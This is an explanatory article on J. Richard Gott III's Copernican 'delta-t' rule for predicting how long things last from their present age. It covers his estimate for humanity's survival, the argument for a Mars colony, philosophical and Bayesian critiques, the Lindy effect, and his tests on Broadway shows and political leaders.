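# J. Richard Gott III's Copernican argument for estimating how long humanity will last

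## Gott's argument and what he concluded from it

J. Richard Gott III's Copernican argument, which he also calls the delta-t argument, is a method for estimating how long something will last from its present age alone. It rests on the Copernican principle, the assumption that an observer's position is not special. Gott applies this principle, which astronomers mostly use for places, to moments in time. He reasons that anyone who encounters a thing at an ordinary point in its lifetime can estimate from its age how much longer it will last. He published the idea in *Nature* on 27 May 1993 and applied it there to *Homo sapiens*, concluding that our species has a 95% chance of dying out between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years from now. Physicists and philosophers have disputed the argument ever since, some because they think the inference is invalid, others because they doubt that a rule tested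 on theatre runs applies to humanity.

Gott is an astrophysicist known for his work in cosmology and general relativity. He earned a mathematics degree from Harvard in 1969 and a doctorate from Princeton in 1972, according to Closer To Truth's *J. Richard Gott III*. He began teaching at Princeton in 1976 and is now an emeritus professor there. Outside his field he is best known for work on whether Einstein's equations permit time travel, which Dumenigo (2002), in *Gott Time?*, placed alongside that of Kip Thorne and Stephen Hawking.

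### The Berlin Wall

Gott had the idea on holiday in the summer of 1969, between Harvard and Princeton, when he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand. In *A grim reckoning* (1997), an essay for *New Scientist*, he recalled that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations. But he knew that the date of his trip had not been determined by anything in the Wall's history, such as its construction or fall.

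So he treated his visit as a random moment in the Wall's existence. Such a moment has a 50% chance of falling in the middle two quarters of that existence. At the start of this middle half, one quarter of the Wall's life has passed and three quarters remain, so the future is three times as long as the past. At the end, the proportions are reversed, and the future is a third as long as the past. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott told a friend that it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years.

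The Wall came down in November 1989, twenty years later, after standing for 28 years. Gott had seen it about 29% of the way through its existence, just inside the middle half. A prediction made at even odds comes true half the time by luck, so one success proves little, but it persuaded Gott that the reasoning was worth setting out properly.

### From the Wall to a rule

For the *Nature* paper he replaced 50% with 95%, the level of confidence that scientists more often ask for. If the moment of observation is random, there is a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95% of the thing's lifetime, with 2.5% cut off at each end. Now 2.5% is one fortieth. An observer at the very start of the middle stretch has 1/40 of the lifetime behind and 39/40 ahead, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. An observer at the very end of it has 39/40 behind and 1/40 ahead. Write t_past for the time the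 thing has already lasted and t_future for the time it still has to go, and the 95% limits are

t_past / 39 < t_future < 39 × t_past

Any other level of confidence works the same way. Let r be the fraction of the total lifetime that has gone by, and suppose that r is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The ratio of future to past is then (1 − r)/r. This ratio is at least some number Y exactly when r is no greater than 1/(1 + Y), and the chance of that is 1/(1 + Y) itself. Hence the general form of Gott's rule:

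P(t_future ≥ Y × t_past) = 1/(1 + Y)

When Y is 1, the formula gives a 50% chance that a thing of any age will last at least as long again as it has so far. All the figures below come from the same formula.

| Y | Chance of lasting at least Y times the present age again | Berlin Wall, 8 years old in 1969 | Human spaceflight, 32 years old in 1993 | *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
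| 1/39 | 97.5% | 2.5 months | 10 months | 5,100 years |
| 1/3 | 75% | 2⅔ years | 10⅔ years | 67,000 years |
| 1 | 50% | 8 years | 32 years | 200,000 years |
| 3 | 25% | 24 years | 96 years | 600,000 years |
| 39 | 2.5% | 312 years | 1,248 years | 7.8 million years |

The distribution has such a long tail that the average future lifetime is infinite, so the median and the limits are the useful numbers. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, defines a thing's lifetime as the period during which somebody can observe it. That period ends when the thing disappears or when nobody is left to observe it, whichever happens first. For example, a nuclear war that killed everyone would have ended the Wall's lifetime even if the Wall had remained standing.

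Two terms from the later dispute, "prior" and "reference class", already apply here. A prior is the set of probabilities that a person assigns to the possible total lifetimes before taking the present age into account. A Kremlin specialist in 1969 would have had a fairly definite prior about the Wall. Gott had almost none, and he later expressed such ignorance with a standard formula, the Jeffreys prior, which leads to the same limits. A reference class is the set of moments or observers from which one treats oneself as randomly drawn. For the Wall, it was the moments of the Wall's existence. For our species, Gott sometimes refers to a random moment in human history and sometimes to a random human being. Counting births instead of years changes the numbers, because far more people are alive in some centuries than in others.

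### The estimate for our species

Gott thinks the Copernican principle deserves trust because it has worked before. When Edwin Hubble found that galaxies were receding from us in every direction, our own galaxy seemed to be at the centre of a great explosion. Astronomers concluded instead that observers in every galaxy must see the same thing. In StarTalk's *A Cosmic Conversation with J. Richard Gott III*, a podcast episode from November 2024, Gott adds that Big Bang models built on that assumption led George Gamow's students to predict leftover microwave radiation at about 5 degrees above absolute zero. Radio astronomers later found it at 2.7 degrees. Gott explains that the principle keeps working because there are, by definition, few special places and many ordinary ones, so an observer is more likely to be in an ordinary one.

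These successes all concern position in space. The estimate for humanity also assumes that our date within the history of our species is as unremarkable as our location in the universe. Given that assumption, the estimate follows from the age of *Homo sapiens*, about 200,000 years. A thirty-ninth of that is 5,100 years, and 39 times that is 7.8 million years.

Adding humanity's past to its estimated future gives a total lifetime of between 205,000 and 8 million years, and Gott emphasizes that this is ordinary for a species. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, the Neanderthals about 300,000, and *Tyrannosaurus rex* 2.5 million. Mammal species last 2 million years on average. Gott also made a second estimate that ignored our age and treated us as a typical mammal species. If the lifetimes of mammal species follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 million years, such a species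 has a 95% chance of lasting between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. He calls the similarity between the two results "sobering".

The upper limits agree closely, but the lower ones differ by a factor of ten. The top of the range for the total lifetime is 39 times the bottom, so the average mammal species' lifetime could hardly have fallen outside it. The comparison shows that Gott's figure is not absurd, but many other methods could have passed the same check.

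Gott also draws a causal conclusion from the comparison with other species. In PBS's *J. Richard Gott III*, he said that we are cleverer than they are but so far have not lasted conspicuously longer. He argues that as long as we stay on one planet, we face much the same dangers as they did, including epidemics, changes in climate and asteroid collisions, and should expect a similar fate on a similar timescale.

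### Why technology does not reassure him

Gott's 1997 essay addresses the objection that humans, unlike other mammals, have invented spaceflight, genetic engineering and computers, so ours may be the age in which a species escapes the usual odds. His answer has two parts.

Gott explains away the impression that we live at a turning point. A randomly chosen person probably lives in a century when the population is high, since that is when most people live. More discoveries are also made in those centuries, because there are more people to make them. A typical person should therefore expect to see many remarkable inventions, whether or not any of them changes the fate of the species.

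The second part is a calculation about a future secured by some discovery. Suppose that an invention of our century guaranteed our lineage another billion years. Nearly all of the intelligent observers in that lineage would then live after the invention, so it would be very odd to be among the few who lived before it. A billion years is 5,000 times our present age, so by Gott's rule the chance of lasting that long is 1 in 5,001, or about 0.02%. Gott suggests that anyone who expects technology to deliver such a future ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?"

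The question matters only if intelligent machines and engineered descendants belong to the same reference class as the person asking it. Gott assumes they do, since they too would be intelligent observers descended from us. Someone who rejected this assumption could expect the machines to have a long future without finding it strange to be human now.

### The Galaxy and the second planet

Gott's most drastic conclusion is that humanity has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of colonizing the whole Galaxy. He estimates that doing so would multiply the human population by about a billion, which would put everyone alive today among the first billionth of all humans. In 2024 he made the same point by counting planets, arguing that if humans eventually settle a billion habitable worlds, you would be unlikely to find yourself on the first.

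Gott illustrates this reasoning with simple comparisons. He told StarTalk that only eleven people have ever been born in Antarctica, so nobody should expect to be one of them. When he checked, about half of the world's countries had fewer than 7 million inhabitants, but 97% of people lived in the more populous half, so a random person should expect to come from a large country. In *How to Predict Everything*, an article for *The New Yorker*, Ferris (1999) explains that you are so often in the longest supermarket queue because most of the people waiting are in it. Gott infers that our species probably has a larger population than the median intelligent species, and that if there were many galactic empires, you would most likely find yourself living in one.

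We live on our home planet rather than a colony, and Gott uses this to answer the question attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where all the extraterrestrials are. Centauri Dreams' *Odds on the Human Future* (2007) quotes Gott as saying that a significant fraction of them "must be sitting on their home planets". If most intelligent observers lived on colonies, our being on our home planet would make us special. The 1993 paper extends this reasoning to a forecast for astronomers. Science Frontiers quotes its conclusion that we should not expect to find a civilization anywhere in our Galaxy that has built a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the whole output of a star.

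Gott wrote in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993) that humanity is unlikely to settle the Galaxy because "living things usually do not live up to their maximum potential". Most acorns, for example, do not become oaks. He does not claim that settling the Galaxy is physically impossible.

Gott uses the same formula to give us a 50% chance of settling at least one other planet. Earth is first on a list, in order of settlement, of all the planets on which humans will ever be born. If a person's place on this list is random, the chance of being in its first half is 50%, and Earth is in the first half whenever the list has two or more planets. The chance of being in the first tenth is 10%, and Earth is in the first tenth if the list has ten or more. In general, the chance that humans will live on at least N planets is 1/N, so the chance for a billion planets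 is one in a billion.

The modest hope and the bleak forecast are therefore consistent, but the quick version of the argument has a gap. One in a billion is the chance that a random member of a galaxy-filling species would live on its first planet. Estimating the chance that we will become such a species also requires a prior, and Gott's critics have many objections to his.

### Mars before the money runs out

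Gott bases his policy on the even odds of settling a second planet. In 1993 human spaceflight was 32 years old, and the rule gave it between 10 months and 1,248 more years. The upper figure counts only years in which people fly, however long the interruptions. Both limits are much smaller than those for the species. Gott therefore argues that we are likely to lose the ability to leave the Earth long before we die out, and that if we have founded no colony by then, we will be stranded here with the risks that kill off other mammals.

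Gott's remedy is a self-supporting colony on Mars, as a kind of life insurance. It might "as much as double" our long-term prospects by giving us two chances instead of one. The colony has to support itself because he thinks the most likely failure is political. A later government may decide that rockets cost too much, just as Egypt stopped building pyramids and China gave up its great voyages of exploration. Colonists could then carry on if they no longer needed supplies. He told PBS that the real space race is whether we colonize before we foolishly decide to quit.

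By 2006 spaceflight was 45 years old and had, by the rule, a 50% chance of lasting another 45. Gott took this as his deadline and asked whether a Mars colony could be founded by then with no more lifting power than before. NASA had put about 10,500 tons into low Earth orbit in those 45 years, counting only its Saturn V and Shuttle launches. By the engineer Robert Zubrin's calculations, the same effort could land about 2,150 tons on Mars. That is more than four times what a colony of eight men and women would need, which is 400 tons at the physicist Gerard O'Neill's figure of 50 tons per person, plus 101 tons for transport and emergency return vehicles. If each couple had four children, the eight founders would have 8,000 descendants after 300 years and 8 million after 600.

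These calculations cover only transport. They do not show that eight people with 400 tons of equipment could sustain a colony on Mars indefinitely, which the plan depends on. The doubling is also a best case, because it assumes that the colony is as durable as the Earth and that no single disaster could end both.

The deadline also moves two years later for each year that human spaceflight survives. When Gott first did the calculation in 1993, the even-odds date for the end of human spaceflight was 2025. In 2006 it was 2051. In 2026, with spaceflight 65 years old, it is 2091. The rule should work this way, because survival is evidence of durability, but a government that missed Gott's deadline could always apply the rule again and get a later one.

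Neil deGrasse Tyson, Gott's friend and the host of StarTalk, raised a different objection in 2024. He argued that any civilization able to make Mars habitable could deflect an asteroid or repair the Earth for less money. Gott answered that the danger may take us by surprise, and recalled that passengers on the *Titanic* were reluctant to board the first lifeboats. Tyson said an unforeseen threat was the one argument he could accept. The exchange shows that the case for a colony as insurance depends little on the delta-t argument, which adds a reason to act soon.

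### Where Gott would not use the rule

Gott did not hold that the rule works for everything. In 1997 he gave a friend's wedding as an example of when not to use it. The guests are there to see the marriage begin, so the moment is special, and the fact that the marriage is a few minutes old is no guide to how long it will last. The same guests could apply the rule to the marriage on an ordinary day some years later.

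The Universe is another exception. Intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang, so they could not have observed the Universe at a random moment in its whole history. However, Gott uses its age to argue that intelligent life descended from the Earth will probably end. If such life were going to last forever, nearly all of its members would find it almost as old as the Universe, but we find it far younger.

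Gott also prefers actuarial data, meaning records of how long similar things have lasted, where they exist. A person who wants to know how long he will live should consult statistics on the life spans of people who have died. Gott compares his rule to a telescope that locates an X-ray source within a large box on the sky. A sharper telescope may later place the source within a smaller box, but the first reading was still correct. He believes that no more precise method exists for the human race, because we have no records of other intelligent species.

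This restriction is slightly at odds with his own use of the fossil record. The lifetimes of mammal species are a kind of actuarial data, and they would raise the lower limit for our future from 5,100 years to 50,000. Gott argues that the mammal figures apply only if we are typical mammals, which the delta-t argument does not assume. But it does assume that we are typical observers, and it isn't clear which assumption is more plausible.

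### Later statements

Gott has repeated the argument for three decades with little change. He presented it at a Royal Society of Canada symposium in November 1998, in a paper published as *The Copernican principle and human survivability* (1999). His popular book *Time Travel in Einstein's Universe* (2001) devotes a chapter to it, and a review on Preposterous Universe lists it as one of the book's three main subjects. *Why humans must leave Earth* (2007) again made the case for colonies to *New Scientist* readers. Gott also wrote the last chapter, "Our Future in the Universe", of *Welcome to the Universe* (2016), a book he, Strauss and Tyson based on a course they had taught together at Princeton.

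In his 2024 StarTalk conversation with Tyson, Gott again put the odds against humanity filling the Galaxy at a billion to one and the chance of colonizing a second planet at 50 percent. He also adapted the question he had put to believers in technology in 1997 to the subject of Mars, telling Tyson that you should ask yourself why you are not a space colonist.

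## Whether a thing's age can predict how long it will last

*Nature* published the first replies to Gott on 10 March 1994, including one from P. Buch that objected to a step in Gott's reasoning. If we observe a thing at a random moment, there is a 95% chance that we catch it in the middle 95% of its total duration, whatever that duration is. Gott reverses this to conclude that a thing of any given age has a 95% chance of a total duration between the matching limits. But the spread of ages among things of one duration does not determine the spread of durations among things of one age. The physicist Carlton Caves illustrates the problem with a baseball game in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). Half the people at the game are in the first half of their lives, but a 60-year-old there does not have an even chance of reaching 120.

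Buch argued that the observer needs a prior for the thing's total duration, because that duration is unknown. The observer should then update the prior on the thing's age using Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence.

The biostatistician Steven Goodman (1994), in *Future prospects discussed*, objected instead that Gott relied on the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally probable when nothing is known about them. The results then depend on which quantity one chooses to treat as unknown. *Nature* was 123 years old when Gott wrote, and his rule gave it between 3 and 4,800 more years. But someone who doesn't know how many years remain doesn't know the cube of that number either. Applying Gott's limits to the cubes reduces the factor of 39 to its cube root, about 3.4, and the forecast becomes 36 to 417 years. Higher powers narrow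 the interval towards a future exactly as long as the past, while roots widen it towards zero and infinity.

### Gott's prior

Gott answered both letters in the same issue. According to the philosopher Elliott Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, Gott replied to Goodman that some versions of the principle of indifference are sound, including the Copernican principle. He replied to Buch that someone who has no idea how long a thing will last should use the Jeffreys prior, which makes the probability of a total duration T proportional to 1/T. This gives equal weight to every tenfold range, so a duration of 1 to 10 years is as probable as one of 10 to 100.

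The calculation then takes three lines:

Prior: p(T) ∝ 1/T

Probability of the observed age, if the total is T: p(t_past | T) = 1/T, provided T ≥ t_past

Updated probability: p(T | t_past) = t_past / T², for T ≥ t_past

The middle line is the Copernican assumption that we are equally likely to observe the thing at any moment of its life. Multiplying the first two lines gives 1/T², and the factor t_past makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding up the probability of all total durations longer than (1 + Y) × t_past gives 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's rule.

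Buch objected that the Jeffreys prior is not a proper probability distribution because its total is infinite. Gott replied that only the updated distribution has to add up to 1, and it does. In an earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Caves agrees with Gott on this but rejects the derivation on other grounds.

The Jeffreys prior also partly answers Goodman. Cubing every duration stretches the tenfold ranges equally, so the Jeffreys prior for years is also the Jeffreys prior for cubes of years. His objection still applies to the middle line, which spreads the observation evenly over years rather than over their cubes. But years are the natural choice there, because a tourist's travel dates don't tend to follow the cube of a wall's age.

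Harold Jeffreys, the statistician after whom the prior is named, illustrated it in 1939 with a traveller who changes trains in a foreign town of unknown size and boards the first tram he sees, number 100. He wants to estimate how many trams the town has, assuming they are numbered from 1 upwards. The calculation above gives a 50% chance of 200 or more and a 10% chance of 1,000 or more. Gott notes that the Copernican principle gives the same answer directly, since half of all passengers ride on trams in the first half of the numbering. He takes the match as evidence that the prior is correct. But a reader who doubts the Copernican principle can conclude only that the two assumptions are either both right or both wrong.

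The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave a more independent argument. A person who has no idea of a thing's timescale should hold the same opinion whether time is measured in minutes or years, and only a prior proportional to 1/T stays the same under every such change of units.

It is also unclear whether any prior can express ignorance. In *Cosmic Confusions*, Norton (2010) argues that Bayesian probability cannot distinguish a lack of support for a hypothesis from evidence against it. He thinks some surprising results in cosmology come from this defect and not from facts about the world. The Jeffreys prior may have this problem, because treating each tenfold range of durations as equally probable is already a definite assumption about how long things last.

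### The chance of finding a thing in progress

Caves mainly objects that the derivation ignores how the observer came across the thing. A moment chosen at random from history will usually fall before a given thing begins or after it ends. Longer-lasting things are more likely to be in progress at that moment, so finding one in progress is already evidence of a long duration.

Suppose that equal numbers of things last 10 years and 100 years, and that they begin at random dates. At any moment, ten times as many of the 100-year things are in progress. But only a tenth of those are less than ten years old, so the two kinds are equally common among things that young. A five-year-old thing is therefore equally likely to be of either kind. Gott's calculation leaves out the greater number of 100-year things in progress, and so makes the short duration ten times as probable as the long one.

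In general, finding the thing in progress multiplies the prior probability of each total duration T by T, which cancels the factor of 1/T from observing it at a random moment. Learning its age therefore rules out durations shorter than that age and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Caves finds this obvious once stated, because the prior already includes everything you believe about how long the thing would last if it reached its present age. He concludes that the Copernican principle adds nothing to the forecast.

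The philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out this selection effect in 1997. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), the physicist Ken Olum applied similar reasoning to humanity, arguing that each of us is more likely to exist if humanity lasts a long time.

Caves accepts a version of Gott's rule for a thing whose age nobody knows. If you find a ticking timer and can't see its dial, there is an even chance that it is in the first half of its run. This is true of any timer, but you can't use it to predict when the timer will stop until you read the dial, and then your prediction depends on what you know about timers.

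He tests the rule on an excited atom. Atoms of its kind decay after 20 minutes on average, and this one has been excited for 15. Gott's rule gives it a one-in-five chance of lasting at least another 60 minutes, which is four times its age. But an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't change with age, so the true chance is e⁻³, or about 5%. Gott agreed that his rule fails here because the decay rate is known, and said he meant it for cases in which the rate is unknown.

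### Ignorance of what?

Gott therefore has an answer to Caves, which he explains with Jeffreys's trams. If the traveller boards a tram in his home town instead of an unfamiliar one, the town is probably larger than one picked at random, because more people live in large towns. In the same way, a thing found in progress probably lasts longer than average. Gott grants that someone who knows how town sizes are distributed must correct for this, and that the correction cancels the effect of the tram's number. But he denies that it does so when the scale is unknown.

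In terms of durations, his calculation assumes that things end at a constant rate λ. Among those in progress, the probability of a total duration T is proportional to λ²T e^(−λT), which already includes Caves's extra factor of T for longer durations. If λ is unknown and has its own Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/λ, then integrating over λ gives 1/T. This is the Jeffreys prior for T, so Gott's rule still follows.

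The algebra is correct, but the result depends on which things the ignorance about the rate applies to. Gott assumes ignorance about the rate for things already found in progress. If he instead assumed ignorance about the rate for all things that ever begin, finding one in progress would be evidence of a low rate, and the factor of T would not disappear. The updated probabilities would then be proportional to 1/T, which has an infinite total, so no forecast would follow.

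Caves, arguing from the other side, reaches almost the same conclusion. By his method, Gott's rule requires a prior proportional to 1/T² for all things, which he notes is equivalent to a Jeffreys prior for the things in progress. He even calls the rule "your best bet" when you can identify no timescale, past or future. The two men therefore agree about when the rule holds but disagree about how often anyone knows so little.

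Caves thinks few things lack a characteristic timescale. He argues that a journal's managers and loyal readers are replaced within a generation, so a forecast for *Nature* should take account of human lifetimes. To show how much this matters, he compared Gott's rule with two simple models that have a 60-year timescale.

| Risk that *Nature* closes, per year, at age T | Chance of another 123 years after 1993 | Chance of another 492 years |
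|---|---|---|
| 1/T (Gott's rule) | 50% | 20% |
| Falls with age, but more slowly than 1/T | 30.5% | 2.9% |
| Constant at 1/60 | 12.9% | 0.03% |

Caves offers the models as illustrations, not forecasts. Their predictions differ most for the distant future, which nobody can check soon. Gott does not deny that such timescales exist, but he uses the Jeffreys prior because he does not know what they are. Caves thinks even a rough guess at them is better than none.

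In *Against the Copernicans* (2007), the philosopher Brian Weatherson found a contradiction in applying the rule to everything. Suppose play A has run for ten weeks and play B for five. The rule gives B an even chance of running for another five weeks. It gives the same chance to the state of affairs "A and B are both running", which has also lasted five weeks. The two probabilities can be equal only if A is certain to be running in five weeks whenever B is. Yet the rule gives A alone only a two-in-three chance of lasting that long.

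One reader objected that Weatherson had chosen special moments, which Gott's rule excludes. Weatherson answered that if merely knowing what an event consists of makes the moment special, the rule will hardly ever apply. Other readers argued that the joint run of the two plays cannot have the same prior as each play's own run, since the joint run ends as soon as either play closes. If the plays are independent, the chance that both survive is one in three. Weatherson's example refutes the idea that Gott's rule is the right response to knowing nothing but an age, but it leaves open the narrower claim that the rule suits some things whose timescale we don't know.

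### A critic changes his mind

In *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), the philosophers Monton and Roush argued that Gott was not justified in assuming that the human race will end, that some versions of his argument conflict with Bayesian updating, and that the argument is self-refuting.

Gott dismisses an endless future for the same reason he gave in the case of intelligent life descended from the Earth. He also applies this reasoning to the musical *Cats*, which was advertised as "Now and Forever". If *Cats* really ran forever, its audience in 1993, when the show was far younger than the Universe, would have been extraordinarily early among all who ever saw it.

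This reply works only if the audience of 1993 was a random draw from everyone who will ever see the show. On Caves's analysis, the age of *Cats* rules out only runs shorter than that age. Anyone who initially gave the show a small probability of running forever should therefore raise that probability slightly each year it survives. Nobody needs an argument to doubt that a musical will run forever, but Monton and Roush were asking about humanity, and the assumption of a random draw is more contentious there.

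By January 2005 Bradley Monton had changed his mind and added a note to the online record of the 2001 paper, saying that he now thought Gott's argument "mostly right", provided one has no other information. He and Brian Kierland then published a defence of the argument, *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006).

Monton and Kierland imagine a visitor to a park of geysers who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. A clock beside each geyser shows how long it has been erupting. In Gott's retelling, one has been going for ten minutes and another for ten years. It would be no surprise if the ten-minute geyser stopped while the visitor was watching, but it would be remarkable to arrive just before the ten-year one stopped. Monton and Kierland conclude that the visitor should expect the older geyser to keep erupting for longer. Sober holds that only data can show whether age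 predicts survival, so he would make no forecast for either geyser. Monton and Kierland find his position coherent but hard to maintain in practice.

Jaynes's argument also applies to the park. A visitor who misread "years" as "minutes" would want to correct the forecast by changing its units and keeping its numbers. Only the Jeffreys prior allows this at every scale.

Monton and Kierland also show that the rule, at least in its Jeffreys form, gives the same answer whether the visitor applies it afresh after a wait or updates the earlier forecast. A geyser that has lasted ten minutes has a one-in-four chance of reaching 40. It has an even chance of reaching 20, and a geyser that has reached 20 has an even chance of reaching 40, which also gives a one-in-four chance overall.

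Monton and Kierland do not defend every use Gott has made of the rule. If a tour bus takes you to see a geyser start, you can't use its age to predict how long it will last, because you would have seen it young however long it was going to last. But if a ranger takes you to see a geyser's single burst of purple liquid, the rule still applies, as long as you have no idea whether purple bursts come early or late. The rule is unsuitable for marriages because people already know roughly how long marriages last. Still, a couple married for years will probably stay together longer than one married for weeks. Monton and Kierland call this kind of change in expectation a "Gott-like shift", meaning that greater age points to a longer future but not by Gott's exact figures. For adult humans, greater age points to a shorter future.

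They answer Caves and Olum by arguing that a prior can describe the things that exist now instead of all the things that ever exist. Such a prior already allows for the greater chance of finding long-lived things, so multiplying by T would count this twice. They admit that rationality does not require either choice, but they find it natural for the prior to express ignorance about the geysers in front of you. Gott's own calculation depends on that choice, and this argument is their strongest reply.

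Monton and Kierland add that the factor of T is itself an assumption, since it requires things to begin at random dates. If all the geysers in the park happened to be erupting now, a visitor would be no more likely to find the long-lived ones. A visitor who tends to meet geysers at a particular stage should also not treat every age as equally likely. In both cases the cancellation fails and age carries some information of its own, so Caves's result is not universal either. In the first case, which they admit is somewhat far-fetched, a visitor who starts from the Jeffreys prior gets exactly Gott's numbers. In the second, what age predicts depends on the facts about the geysers.

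The geyser example is also only a weak objection to Caves. If your prior covers everything from minutes to centuries, ruling out all durations below ten years leaves mostly long ones, so you will expect the older geyser to outlast the younger. Caves thinks this expectation comes entirely from the prior, and he objects to the claim that the random timing of a visit produces it.

### The Lindy effect

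The tendency of older things to have longer futures is called the Lindy effect, and people have found reasons for it that don't involve random observers. Gott's rule is the special case in which a thing's risk of ending at age T is 1/T per unit of time, so a ten-year-old thing has a risk of about 10% a year and a hundred-year-old thing about 1%.

Gott's example is the Seven Wonders of the World. When Antipater of Sidon listed them in the second century BC, the Hanging Gardens of Babylon and the Colossus of Rhodes were already gone. The lighthouse of Alexandria, the mausoleum at Halicarnassus, Artemis's temple at Ephesus and Zeus's statue at Olympia were comparatively young, and all four have since disappeared. Only the pyramids, which were then more than 2,000 years old, are still standing.

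Monton and Kierland point out that part of the appeal of this example comes from a different kind of reasoning. The best explanation for why the pyramids have lasted so long is that they are sturdily built, which also makes them likely to last a long time yet. That inference is based on the pyramids themselves, so it would hold even for a visitor who had carefully chosen when to come.

The effect can also arise when nothing becomes sturdier with age. A population might contain both fragile and durable things, each with its own constant risk of ending. The fragile ones mostly end early, so durable ones make up a growing share of the survivors, and the average risk among the survivors falls. If all rates of ending are equally common at the start, the average risk among things that reach age T is exactly 1/T. Gott's rule then holds for a thing picked from the survivors, even though no individual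 thing's prospects have improved, and without any assumption about the moment of observation.

*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a study of how long signals from alien technologies might last, cites work by the philosopher Toby Ord showing that many different mechanisms produce the Lindy effect. Ord also thinks the effect is a useful guide when we know little about lifespans. The study assumes that the probability of a total duration T is proportional to T^(−α), where a larger α means fewer long-lasting things. Gott's rule corresponds to an α of 2. With an α of 3, older things still have longer futures, but the chance that something will last as long again as it already has falls from one in two to one in four. Evidence that old things tend to outlast young ones therefore supports the Lindy effect but doesn't confirm Gott's figures.

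## How the rule has done on plays, politicians and dogs

The first news reports of Gott's paper treated it as prophecy. The Associated Press began its headline with "Repent", and *The New York Times* wrote of limits on human existence. The Science Musings column *Astrophysicist's apocalyptic ideas are 95% meaningless* (1993) soon objected that the method could equally well give a 99% chance that humanity will last between 1,005 and 39.8 million more years, and that no experiment could verify or falsify the Copernican principle.

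Gott began an experiment on the day of publication. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that evidence must be able to refute a good scientific hypothesis. He thinks his formula meets this standard because anyone can wait and see whether its predictions come true.

### Forty-four shows and 313 leaders

On 27 May 1993 Gott found 44 plays and musicals listed in *The New Yorker* as running on and off Broadway. He telephoned each theatre to ask when its show had opened, and used only that date to calculate a 95% interval for how much longer it would run. By the time Ferris profiled him in July 1999, 36 shows had closed, all inside their intervals. In 2007 Gott reported that 40 had closed, again all inside their intervals, and the other four had outlasted their lower limits. By 2016, 42 had closed, according to an article quoted in *Please remember to return your library books before then*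 (2017), a MetaFilter discussion. Gott remarked that he could be wrong about the last two and still score 95%.

One of those two was probably *Perfect Crime*, a whodunit that opened off Broadway in April 1987. It was still running in April 2026, after 15,547 performances, according to BroadwayWorld's *PERFECT CRIME Celebrates 39th Anniversary Off-Broadway* (2026). It had been running for six years when Gott made his list, so it will exceed his upper limit only if it runs until about 2231.

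A perfect score is slightly better than the 95% success rate Gott predicted. If each prediction independently had a 95% chance of success, all 44 would succeed about one time in ten.

He ran a larger test on the 313 people who were heads of state or government of independent countries on the same day. In his 2007 paper, he counted 295 correct predictions, 17 wrong ones and one still undecided, assuming that nobody stays in office past the age of 100. Of the decided predictions, 94.55% were correct.

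In September 1993, Landsberg, Dewynne and Please applied Gott's formula in *Nature* to Britain's Conservative government, which had been in power for 14 years. It lost office 3.6 years later.

| | Age when predicted | 95% interval for the future | Actual future |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol* (play) | 7 days | 4 hours to 273 days | 10 days |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* (musical) | 24 days | 15 hours to 936 days | 765 days |
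| *Oleanna* (play) | 226 days | 6 days to 24 years | 234 days |
| *Miss Saigon* (musical) | 777 days | 20 days to 83 years | 2,803 days |
| *Cats* (musical) | 3,885 days | 100 days to 415 years | 2,663 days |
| John Major as prime minister | 938 days | 24 days to 100 years | 1,435 days |
| Saddam Hussein as president of Iraq | 5,064 days | 130 days to 541 years | 3,604 days |
| Democratic control of the US Senate | 2,336 days | 59 days to 249 years | 586 days |
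| Democratic control of the US House | 14,024 days | 359 days to 1,497 years | 586 days |
| Conservative government in Britain | 14 years | 4.3 months to 546 years | 3.6 years |

Some of these successes were close. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* would have exceeded its upper limit if it had run another six months. Other predictions were very unlikely to fail. Gott also counted Queen Elizabeth II's reign as a success, but its upper limit was 1,611 years. Any leader with more than two years in office has an upper limit of at least 78 years, so in practice the formula can miss only if that leader leaves almost at once. The cases are also not all independent, since the Democrats lost the House and the Senate on the same day.

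### Why a score near 95% was likely

Caves accepts that the formula works for samples like these, but he thinks this is trivial. In a large sample of things in progress, chosen without regard to age and with starting dates spread evenly over time, about 95% will be in the middle 95% of their lifetimes, whatever the distribution of those lifetimes. Gott's interval is correct for exactly those things. Statisticians call the share of correct intervals in a sample its coverage.

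A rule can succeed for most people and still have very bad odds for some individuals. Suppose everyone lived to exactly 80 and there were equal numbers of people at every age. Gott's interval would fail for anyone over 78 and for anyone under two, who would have more than 39 times their present age still to live. It would succeed for the other 95% of the population. But it would not have a 95% chance of success at any particular age, because everyone of the same age would get the same result.

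Gott made a similar calculation for real people using actuarial tables, and found that his formula should be right for 96% of everyone alive in May 1993. It should be right more often for the middle-aged than for the very young and the very old. He concluded that the argument "performs as advertised". But Caves points out that the same formula gave Gott, who was then 46, a one-in-three chance of living past 139.

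A score near 95% suggests that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day for theatres and governments. If Gott had picked a day when most of the shows had only just opened, many would have outlasted their upper limits and he would have scored poorly. The score does not show that half of all six-year-old shows run for another six years. Testing that would require grouping shows by age and counting how many in each group lasted as long again.

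### Bill Clinton's time in office

On 27 May 1993, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and he went on to serve another 2,795. Gott calculated three intervals for how much longer Clinton would serve, each using more information than the last.

| Information used | 95% interval for days remaining | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|
| Time in office so far | 3 to 4,953 | about 1,500 |
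| Lengths of earlier presidencies | 72 to 4,295 | 60 |
| Earlier presidencies and constitutional rules | 226 to 2,796 | 12 |

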